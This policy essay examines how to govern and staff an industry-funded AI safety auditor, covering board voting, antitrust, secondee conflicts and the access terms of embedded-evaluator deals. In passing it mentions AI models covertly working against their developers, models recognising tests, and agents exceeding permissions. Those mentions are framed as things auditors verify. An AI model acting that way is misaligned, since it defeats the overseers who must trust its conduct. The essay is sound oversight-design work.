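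The independent directors should also hire, pay and dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive on a one-year contract that members can decline to renew will guess what they want without being told. A five-year term helps, as does a rule that the board must publish its reasons for a dismissal. Members could interview the finalists and comment in private, because their staff will have to trust the chief executive with details of unreleased models, and engineers will volunteer less information to someone they think is ignorant. ETV Bharat says SAFA's founders approached candidates for chief executive themselves, so SAFA would start with its founders, rather than independent directors, recruiting for the post.

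The body needs its members' technical knowledge most when it writes requirements. For example, a rule to log everything that agents do might create a huge store of customers' private data, and the members' engineers would probably be the first to notice. The engineers should comment on every draft, but the independent directors should have the final vote. If the body publishes the comments with its replies, anyone can see which company proposed vague wording such as "promptly". The vote also needs a deadline, because otherwise a member could block a rule without openly opposing it by repeatedly asking for more studies. A member that can't comply with a new rule in time could apply for a delay, which the body would make public.

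Members' influence over the work plan is easy to overlook. If this year's plan covers biological weapons and leaves the security of model files for later, a member with poor security avoids scrutiny of it for a year, even if every finding is accurate. The auditor's chief executive should write the plan and the independent directors should approve it. Members should tell the auditor when they expect major training runs and releases, so that its staff don't arrive when there is little to see. But members shouldn't see the whole plan, and the auditor could reserve a fifth of its hours for unannounced subjects and dates.

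Anyone who can amend the charter can undo all of these limits, for example by redefining "independent" to include a consultant who earns half her income from a member. But the members have a strong claim to a vote on amendments, because the charter contains the terms they agreed to when they joined. The founders can therefore set different conditions for different amendments. Adding to the members' duties or payments would require the consent of most members, and a member that voted against the change could leave without making the exit payment. Any amendment that weakens the auditor's independence, access or right to publish would require the approval of six of seven independent directors and three months' public notice.

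Company law can undermine these arrangements. In many American states, the voting members of a non-profit corporation have a legal right to elect its directors and approve major changes. Founders can avoid this by creating a corporation without voting members and binding the developers to it by contract. The developers could still be called members, but they would not have those legal rights.

Finally, members might close the body and found a more lenient one. If they got back the unspent money, closing the body in the earlier example would give them its $120 million reserve. The charter should instead pass any remaining money to another organisation with the same purpose, and dissolution should require the votes of nearly all the independent directors. Members may have good grounds to propose dissolution, such as a new public inspectorate that does the same audits. They should also have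 a say in who receives the body's records, which will contain their secrets.

### Counting votes on an eleven-seat board

Suppose a board has three seats for members, seven for independent directors and one for the chief executive. Dismissing the chief executive takes two thirds of those voting, and the chief executive doesn't vote. If the other ten directors all vote, a dismissal takes seven votes, so the independents can do it without the members only if they all agree, and the members need the support of at least four independents.

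This protects a strict chief fairly well, but a lenient one even better. Four votes can block a dismissal, so the three members need only one independent to keep a chief whom the other six want to remove.

Because the required majority is "of those voting", fewer votes are needed if some independents are absent or abstain, while the members can be relied on to turn up.

| Independents voting | Total votes | Votes needed to dismiss | Independents the members need |
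|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| **6** | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| **5** | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| **4** | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| **3** | 6 | 4 | 1 |

A meeting called at short notice in August could therefore remove a chief who would have survived a vote in September. Requiring two thirds of everyone entitled to vote, whether or not they attend, keeps the number of votes needed for removal at seven.

The members gain votes if they can nominate some of the independthe directors and those nominees vote as their nominators wish. If each member nominates one, the members control six votes and need only one more to dismiss the chief. If they nominate four between them, they can dismiss the chief over the objections of all three remaining independents. They need only one nominee to protect a lenient chief from dismissal. In each case, the board still formally has seven independent directors.

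Members can influence a dismissal vote through their choice of nominees, without instructing anyone how to vote. Suppose each of the seven independents has a 30 percent chance of siding with the members over a dismissal, and each decides alone. Four or more will then side with the members about 13 percent of the time. If the members nominate somewhat more sympathetic people, raising each one's chance to 50 percent, they will get at least four votes half the time.

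The members can also change a board gradually by controlling nominations. If two or three of the seven seats fall vacant each year and the members fill them, the members will have chosen at least four independents within two years. The PCAOB avoids this problem because the SEC appoints its whole board.

A simple correction is to let only the seven independent directors vote on dismissing the chief, with five votes needed, and to keep the members out of nominations. The members could still argue their case to the board, but they would have no vote to remove a strict chief or keep a lenient one. Only the independents should vote on requirements too. If all eleven directors decided these by simple majority, the three member directors would need three more votes, and one could come from the chief, who has to get along with them every day. Member directors could still join the discussion and vote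 on ordinary business such as the accounts.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have a joint body that they govern themselves, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to its founding statement, *Our purpose*, the four companies would draw up its charter and arrange its governance and funding. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Unlike a charity, it has no general duty under tax law to leave its assets to a charitable purpose if it closes.

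The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes an organisation led by an executive director, Chris Meserole, overseen by a board of representatives from the member companies, and funded by the members' fees. By June 2025 Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders, according to the Forum's *Membership*. Members must commit to at least three years of financial support, which gives the Forum some of the stability that a notice period would give an auditor.

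The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards development, to advance research on safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Its main concerns are severe risks such as biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It does not lobby, and none of its mandates involves auditing members, issuing findings or imposing penalties.

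Member control suits this work reasonably well, because companies talk more openly in a group they run. But if the same board supervised audits, every director would represent a company being audited. The nuclear industry's INPO has such a board, but its members fear each other's accidents far more than AI developers do.

In 2023 the founding companies of the Frontier Model Forum twice announced plans for an advisory board, with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide the Forum's strategy. The September 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* still referred to a future global advisory board. The current version doesn't mention one. The Forum may get its advice in other ways, but a promise with no date and no place in the charter is easy to abandon. An auditor should have its independent directors in office before it accepts its first payment.

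An early Forum project separated the companies from the recipients of their money. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) announced the AI Safety Fund, with over $10 million from the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists, including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. One donor, the Packard Foundation, had not yet formally committed its share. The fund would support independent researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups, mainly to develop new evaluations and methods of red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws).

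The founders chose the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, to administer the fund. A committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers would advise it. This makes it harder for one company to reward or punish a researcher, although company experts still have a voice in the fund. But the fund pays for better tests, which all developers can use, whereas an auditor's reports may embarrass them. The fund is also small, since its $10 million would run the $120 million-a-year body in the earlier example for about one month.

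### Do developers need an antitrust waiver?

A body that writes rules for competitors also has to comply with antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

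In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and for an antitrust exemption to let competitors work together on it. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he wanted the government to grant a "narrow waiver" for some discussions of safety. Three days later Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said he was suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption because, in his personal view, they want to insulate themselves from challengers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging".

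OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver for such talks. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating an agreement to probe each other's commercial models for weaknesses, with both promising not to keep the other's data.

Others have sought wider protection from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to legislate an exemption. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

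Lehane and Amodei can both be right, because they were talking about different kinds of agreement. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. Mondaq sees this as a model for sharing incident reports and information about flaws in AI models, but not for agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) argues that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat an agreed slowdown as competitors restricting their output.

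Auditing is mostly on the safer side of this line. But the requirement described earlier, that an evaluator receive each model 20 business days before release, delays every member's products. The body can defend the delay as long as the tests need that time and each member decides for itself when to finish a model. A compulsory six-month wait with no tests would be much harder to defend. Hassabis suggested that his proposed body might coordinate a slowdown. Founders should keep that task out of an auditor's mandate unless a law authorises it.

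Officials have offered help, but not an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

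Antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly agreed, though many also wanted guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety within current law. Another warned against letting safety benefits offset harm to competition, and cited the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that an industry can't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. An AI body would face the same objection if it defended a rule by saying that competition makes developers careless.

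Founders can reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter before they launch. They describe their plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Mondaq cautions that such guidance governs only how the agencies enforce the law. Courts may find it persuasive, but a competitor or a state can still sue.

### Rules that shut out competitors

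Companies have used safety standards against rivals before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was due to vote on whether its model electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electric cables in buildings. One of its expert panels had approved the change. Steel conduit makers then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the largest steel conduit maker could not claim immunity from antitrust law for what it had done.

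The standards body can be liable too. In 1982 the US Supreme Court upheld an antitrust judgment against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers over a letter sent in its name. Volunteers on one of its committees, including an executive of a dominant manufacturer, had arranged the letter, which implied that a competitor's boiler safety device broke the society's code. An AI auditor whose members write its official interpretations would run the same risk. Private plaintiffs who win American antitrust cases normally receive three times their losses.

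An AI rule could exclude competitors even if nobody intended it to. For example, no open-weight developer could meet a requirement to be able to withdraw any model after release, however prudent that sounds. This gives some weight to Aidan Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, even though his company, Cohere, competes with the large American developers. The problem becomes more serious if the body succeeds. Failing to meet a voluntary standard does a developer little harm while customers ignore it, but if governments and insurers start asking for a clean finding, a developer without one will lose business.

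Open membership would help limit the members' control. The body should publish its admission criteria, give written reasons for any refusal, and let applicants appeal to the independent directors. The Frontier Model Forum publishes its criteria and defines a frontier model broadly, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. But applicants must also show that they have the resources to develop or deploy such models at scale, that they publish safety guidelines, and that their review processes can delay or suspend a release. These conditions are reasonable for an expert forum, but an auditor should require less, because developers with weak processes need audits more. It could admit any developer that accepts the requirements and pays its levy, and audit non-members at cost.

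Open membership is of little use to a developer that can't meet the body's rules. Before approving a requirement, the independent directors should ask whether a small or open-weight developer could comply, and publish the answer. Prescribing a result instead of a method often helps. If users must not be able to get effective help with making a pathogen, for example, a closed developer can rely partly on filters, while an open-weight one can leave the dangerous material out of its training data. Some open models will still fail, and the body shouldn't lower a safety limit just to let them pass.

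Meetings should have a fixed agenda and a lawyer present, and members shouldn't discuss prices, customers, spending on training, unreleased products or release dates. Mondaq also recommends that companies keep making their own commercial decisions. But engineers can hardly judge whether a test is feasible without talking about their models. The body's staff can meet each member separately and circulate a summary without names, although in a group of three each member may guess who said what.

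American antitrust law gives founders another reason to share power. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards or check compliance with them. An organisation that notifies the government in time also faces claims only for actual losses instead of triple damages. To qualify, an organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus (general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity). A board controlled by three developers would struggle to show that balance. Holland & Knight warns that the Act gives only partial protection to agreements on the pace of AI development. Even for ordinary standards, the Act doesn't protect the companies that take part.

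## Staffing the body from the member firms

Independent directors can approve a strict requirement, but checking whether a member meets it takes someone who understands a developer's systems. Most people with that knowledge work for developers. A member-funded auditor could therefore borrow employees from its members for limited terms (secondees), much as the nuclear industry's INPO does.

There are so few outside experts that the same people appear in several roles. SAFA's founders reportedly considered Paul Christiano as a scientific adviser. He already advises CAISI, and Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that he recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

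Secondees also know things that no public document contains. If developer A tells an inspector that its monitoring software can't cover research runs, an outsider may believe it, but an engineer who installed similar software at developer B may know that adding them takes two weeks. A's engineers will probably also talk more frankly to a visitor who has faced the same problems than to one who needs every term explained.

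If a body with three member firms takes its inspectors from those firms, every inspector works either for the company under inspection or for one of its competitors. When the body inspects firm A, a secondee from A knows where the records are, but also has friends there, owns A's shares and will go back to a manager who remembers the report. A secondee from firm B has no such loyalty, but could learn how A trains its models, and B may win customers if A gets a harsh finding.

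### How career prospects affect judgement

Credit analysts, who judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, often leave rating agencies for companies they have rated. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) used other agencies' ratings of the same companies to estimate what these analysts' ratings would have been without the job move, since other agencies should also have noticed if a company had become safer. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, and market measures of credit quality indicated that those ratings had become less informative. The researchers found no evidence that the analysts inflated their ratings of other companies.

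This happened even though a committee votes on the rating an analyst proposes, as *Rating Analysts* explains. The analyst still has a lot of discretion. An AI body that adds a second signature should therefore make sure the second signer looks at some of the evidence directly.

The prospect of a future job can also make analysts more careful. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) covers 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securitised debt (securities backed by pools of loans) from 2000 to 2009. Kempf measured accuracy by how far a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78 percent more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank. She then used swings in the banks' hiring, and the departures of colleagues who rated other kinds of securities, to estimate how the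 prospect of such a job affected accuracy. When an analyst's chance of getting one rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent.

Kempf also found some favouritism. Optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's job prospects in general, but a bank was more likely to hire an analyst who had rated its deals optimistically. She argues that banning analysts only from joining companies they have recently rated would reduce their effort less than banning all such moves.

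Both studies suggest that the main danger is a tie to one particular company. Secondees face more of this danger than most credit analysts because they know their future employer from the first day.

The favouritism can extend to companies in which the employer has invested. Biwen Zhang of the University of California, Berkeley, studied stock analysts who moved to investment firms. IR Impact's *Sell-side analysts positive on buy-side holdings in year before career transition* (2021) reports that, in the year before moving, they wrote more favourably about shares in which their future employer had large positions. Google has invested heavily in Anthropic, so a secondee from Google might have a reason to judge Anthropic leniently even though the two compete. None of these studies tested whether reviewers judge their employer's competitors too harshly.

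Even small favours may matter. Michael Clement and James Westphal surveyed stock analysts from 2000 to 2003, and 63 percent said they had received favours from company executives. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Business professors show that one good turn elicits better stock ratings* (2007), analysts who had received at least two favours were half as likely to downgrade a company after poor results as those who had received none. Executives may have chosen analysts who already liked them, so the favours may not explain the whole difference. A body can still forbid its inspectors to accept conference trips, personal introductions or private early access to a model, with little burden on anyone.

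### What factory audits show about choosing a team

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory by different teams, controlling for factors such as the number of auditors and how many times the factory had been audited before. The company that supplied the data assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the strictest auditors went to the worst factories.

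Teams reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 4 percent fewer if one of their members had audited the factory before, and 8 percent fewer if the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. More experienced teams reported more violations, although each extra year of experience added less than the one before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses in audit skills reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Graduate degrees made no clear difference.

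Mixed teams reported 7 percent more violations than all-male teams, and all-female teams reported 6 percent more. Most factory workers were women, and auditors told the researchers in interviews that these workers spoke more openly to other women, which may explain the difference. The same pattern may not hold among engineers at an AI developer, but different auditors would probably still hear different things.

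Short and colleagues counted reported violations and had no back-checks to show which reports were right. The effects were also modest compared with the drop in false reports in Gujarat, though the two studies measured different things. A designer should settle who hires, pays and checks the auditors before deciding on the ideal mix of people. Still, the training result suggests that the body can teach some of the skills it would otherwise borrow.

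### The remedies and what they cost

A permanent core staff should lead every inspection and decide every finding, because they don't return to a member firm at the end of a term and a firm can't recall them. If 30 of a body's 90 inspectors were secondees, ten from each of three member firms, one firm could remove a ninth of the inspectors by recalling its secondees. But permanent staff gradually lose touch with how developers work, so they need regular training from people who recently worked at one.

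Permanent staff can have conflicts too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI laboratory staff. He argues that many of METR's people would fail the independence rules for accountants, which would generally treat having lived with or dated someone at the audited company as a conflict. Applying those rules strictly could exclude a good part of such a small field. The body could at least keep people with close personal ties to a developer off that developer's audits.

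The body should bar secondees from auditing their own employer. This excludes the people who know that company best, but the company can name an ordinary employee to answer the inspectors' questions. Inspecting company A with secondees from both B and C makes it harder for one competitor to slant the inspection, but it also lets more competitors see A's information. The two secondees may also share a bias. Both might want A to look bad, or both might go easy on A because its staff will soon inspect their employers.

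The body should pay its secondees directly. If a member firm keeps paying an employee it has seconded, it can reward conduct that helps the firm and call the reward a routine pay rise. The firm can still bear the cost by paying a standard amount per secondee into the body's budget, as long as it can't vary the amount or add to the secondee's pay.

Shares are harder to deal with. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who come from AI companies often can't cash out their equity for some time. Suppose an engineer on a salary of $400,000 owns $4 million of A's shares. If a report lowers A's value by 10 percent, she loses $400,000, as much as she earns in a year. Freezing the shares stops her from trading on what she learns at the body, but she still bears that loss.

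Selling the shares before she starts removes her financial interest in A. If she can't sell, A could replace them with a fixed sum, set at the latest price outside investors paid, and hand the money to a trustee. But she would give up $4 million if A's value doubled during her term, so not many people in her position would volunteer. The body could apply this rule only to inspectors, and let secondees who only build tests or train staff keep their shares, which would stay frozen.

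The rule should cover shares in every developer, except those held through broad funds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for such evaluators, one of which bars them from holding equity in the company they are evaluating. An engineer from B auditing A could meet that criterion while owning millions of dollars of B's shares, whose price might rise if A did badly.

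Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving from industry to audit work and for people moving the other way. The body could keep a former employee of A who joins its permanent staff off A's audits for two years, and bar anyone from taking a job with a developer within a year of inspecting it. This resembles the narrow ban that Kempf prefers, but with only three members, an inspector who visited all of them in one year would have no member left to join. The body can avoid this by assigning each inspector to one or two members and rotating the assignments every few years. Inspectors would then become more familiar with the companies they visit, which was associated with slightly fewer reported violations in the factory audits.

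Waiting periods also raise legal problems. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, and an agreement among developers not to hire the body's staff could raise antitrust questions. It is safer to keep departing inspectors on the payroll for several months and give them work that involves no member's secrets. A secondee from B who has just inspected A could spend the last six months of a two-year term this way. By the end, some of what she learned about A's methods would be out of date, but the body would have got only 18 months of inspections for two years' pay.

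Without a guaranteed right of return, secondees might fear losing their careers if they make a strict finding against another member or support an expensive requirement. Their employer should promise them a post of the same grade and pay, and deposit a year's salary for each secondee, to be paid to them if it breaks the promise. This protects their jobs but not their next promotions, which still depend on the employer's goodwill. Asking people to resign before they join would make them more independent, but probably fewer would come.

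Finally, the body needs a log of recusals, the occasions when someone steps aside because of a conflict of interest. METR mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. This is good practice, but it depends on staff to report their conflicts. American stock analysts had to disclose in their reports if they were seeking a job with a company they covered. Ben Lourie's *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* examined hundreds of relevant reports by analysts who later joined a company they covered and found no disclosures. As far as Lourie knew, FINRA had not acted against any of these analysts.

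An AI body should require both developers and inspectors to report any job talks between them, so that if only one side reports an approach, the body can see that the other left it out. The body should also log when each conflict arose, who stepped aside and who took over. It can publish the totals and keep the names private, since inspectors may hide a job search if their colleagues could read about it.

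### A team of six inspects A

Suppose the body checks whether A meets the earlier requirement to review every alert about its AI agents within 24 hours, and also checks who can copy A's model files. The body has its own permanent staff, plus secondees from A, B and C. The secondees from A are ineligible for this inspection, so the chief executive picks four permanent inspectors and one engineer each from B and C.

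| Team member | Comes from | May see | Part in the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead inspector** | Permanent staff | All the evidence | Writes and signs it |
| **Second inspector** | Permanent staff | All the evidence | Rechecks a sample and countersigns |
| **Security inspector** | Permanent staff | Access records for the model files, on A's premises | Reports to the lead |
| **Data inspector** | Permanent staff | The full list of 4,000 alerts and the records behind them | Draws the sample of 200 and removes trade secrets |
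| **Monitoring engineer** | Secondee from B | 120 sampled alerts, without model names, training details or release dates | Signs a technical note |
| **Monitoring engineer** | Secondee from C | 120 sampled alerts, with the same details removed | Signs a technical note |

Anyone can tell from the time stamps which reviews were late, but deciding whether an employee who closed an alert after three seconds reviewed it at all takes more experience, so the two engineers make that judgement. Together they cover all 200 alerts, 40 of which go to both of them.

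Suppose the engineers from B and C disagree on six of the shared alerts. B's engineer thinks nobody really looked at them, while C's thinks an experienced reviewer could recognise such false alarms at a glance. The lead inspector reads the full records for those six and decides. The second inspector rereads another 20 on which the engineers agreed, in case they share a bias.

METR restricts information in a similar way. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Codenames would hide less in a body with three members, because B's engineer knows B isn't being inspected and only has to guess between the other two companies. Removing details from the alerts protects A better, but it takes time and can hide why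 an alert mattered. The engineers may ask for more detail, and the data inspector keeps a record of what they receive.

Only the lead and the second inspector sign the finding. Neither has worked for A in the past two years or owns shares in any developer. The engineers have no vote on the verdict, but if one of them disagrees, the lead has to reply in writing and keep the objection and the reply on file. This gives some protection against a permanent inspector who has become too friendly with A. A sees the draft so that it can correct errors of fact, while B and C see only what the body publishes.

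In the second week, a recruiter from A writes to the security inspector about a job. She and A both report the message, and it goes into the log. If she declines, she can stay on the team. If she wants to discuss the job, she leaves the inspection and a colleague repeats her most important checks, which might delay the report by a week. A member could use such approaches to disrupt inspections, so the body should treat repeated approaches as interference.

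### Competing with developers for staff

Developers can offer new recruits shares as well as high salaries, but a non-profit auditor has no shares to offer. Suppose a typical secondee earns $350,000 a year in salary and $650,000 in shares. Matching that for 30 people would cost $30 million, a quarter of the $120 million budget in the earlier example. At the roughly $460,000 a head that AVERI budgeted, the same money would pay for about 65 permanent staff. The secondees would also earn far more than the permanent inspectors who direct them, which could make it harder for the body to keep its own staff.

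Strict conflict-of-interest rules can also lower pay. After reforms in 2002 and 2003 stopped American stock analysts from sharing in their banks' income from deals, the median analyst bonus at a big investment bank fell from $940,007 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, according to the Cato Institute. Base salaries stayed at about $175,000. The end of the internet boom probably explains part of the fall, but a body that makes recruits give up their shares should expect to pay higher salaries.

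Small evaluators already have trouble covering several companies at once. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Teams of that size at three developers would need 18 people, probably more than a third of METR's staff. Where one organisation lacks the skills, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or joint teams from several organisations. This would let the body hire a biosecurity specialist for six weeks instead of competing to employ one all year.

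The body will probably have to pay its permanent inspectors more than most non-profits do, and many will probably still leave after a few years. Kempf found that the prospect of a good job later can make people work more carefully now, so this turnover is less of a problem than it seems. The body could give departing inspectors a record of how well their work matched the back-checks. Developers that want competent safety staff would then have a reason to hire the accurate inspectors, provided that the waiting period stops them from joining a company they have just inspected.

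A few secondees would still be useful in the early years, mainly to build tests and teach the permanent staff. The body should cap them at perhaps a fifth of its technical staff, take no more from one member than from another, and lower the cap as its own inspectors gain experience. Small developers that can't spare an engineer shouldn't have to send one.

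## Securing access and the right to publish

The inspectors in the last example could draw their sample from all 4,000 alerts and publish a verdict that A disliked. A private body has no legal power to demand that access or the right to publish, so it needs a contract that every member signs before the first audit. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed terms for access and publication with outside assessors. Each agreement covers only one developer, but they indicate which terms developers will accept and which they resist.

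### What each kind of access can verify

An auditor who can only send questions to a model learns only how it answers those questions. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued early on, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that an audit needs more access than this. An auditor who can examine a model's inner workings can attack it more effectively and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Documents about the model's development help the auditor trace where a problem came from.

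Many claims that a member-funded auditor has to check aren't about the model's answers at all.

| Access | A claim it can help verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Queries to the public model** | The model refuses to help with a cyberattack in the cases tested | How internal versions behave, and whether the model recognised the test |
| **Internal versions, with and without filters** | Even without filters, the model gives no useful help with making a pathogen | Who uses these versions, and for what |
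| **Training records** | Nobody trained the model on the test questions | Whether the list of training runs is complete |
| **Safety documents** | The right managers approved a release before it happened | Whether what they were told was true |
| **Incident logs** | Staff reviewed every alert within 24 hours | Events that set off no alert |
| **Private interviews** | Nobody pressed the safety team to shorten its tests | Whether other people remember it the same way |
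| **Visits to the premises** | Nobody can carry the model files out of a secure area | Copies held elsewhere, such as in a rented data centre |

An auditor's access can be useless if it is to the wrong version of a model or comes at the wrong time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

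An auditor can have good access to a model and still learn little about the company. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using two versions of the model, its unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR could test the model directly, but it received written answers about some of OpenAI's key claims. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before it was published.

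Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with ongoing access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, was preparing to become one and so stood to benefit from the conclusion. But the incident happened before any release, when nobody outside the company was testing.

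Apollo also proposes, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims one at a time. This makes it easier to settle in advance what evidence they need, but it also lets the developer offer claims that are easy to prove. A member-funded auditor can avoid this problem by taking the claims from its own requirements, which apply to every member.

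Suppose a developer claims that none of its AI agents exceeded their permissions last quarter. To check this, the auditor needs a list of all the agents and their permissions, a random sample of their activity (including activity that set off no alert), and interviews with the people who investigated the alerts. If the developer withholds the activity of its research agents, the auditor can't confirm the claim, however carefully it checks everything else. The auditor should then report the requirement as "not verified" and say which evidence was withheld, because otherwise the developer would do better to hide a violation than to let the auditor find it.

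### The pledges of September and the agreements that followed

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in an essay and promised embedded evaluators as a first step. Sam Altman said that day that OpenAI would do the same. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

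The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A source said Anthropic had recently become more open. In its own proposal, published on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

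Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes its agreement with OpenAI. The table compares that agreement with the one between Anthropic and METR.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Six from METR | Six from Apollo, for four months |
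| **Access** | Company computers, office space and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Relevant code and data, results of training runs, and selected models, including versions saved during training |
| **Limits** | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Only agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
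| **Staff** | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | OpenAI selects the employees; Apollo can suggest others |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports with its own conclusions |
| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say publicly whether they were justified | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain their effect |

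Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms on redaction and on sharing information with METR. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on Apollo's access.

OpenAI's other three agreements differ from Apollo's and from one another.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **METR** | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error); a second assessment, of its monitoring, was agreed only in outline | One training run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
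| **Transluce** | Look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| **Goodfire** | Study the inner workings of models during training, to help find and correct faults | The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR sets its own priorities within its one training run, a valuable freedom. Goodfire's task is closer to consulting than to auditing, and a founder shouldn't count such work as an audit, however useful it is to the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

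METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI differ most in how the assessor can follow up an unexpected finding. METR can look at anything at Anthropic that isn't on a list of exclusions, while Apollo can look only at what OpenAI has agreed to show it. Suppose an assessor learns in the sixth week that a second team runs agents under looser rules. At Anthropic, METR could ask that team about them. At OpenAI, Apollo would first have to get the team and its agents added to the agreed scope, which might use up much of its four months.

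Apollo also has to follow a rule on attestation, meaning a formal statement by OpenAI that something is true. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or speak loosely. But if an engineer says that monitoring was off for a weekend and Apollo can't see that weekend's logs, OpenAI can keep this out of the report by not confirming it.

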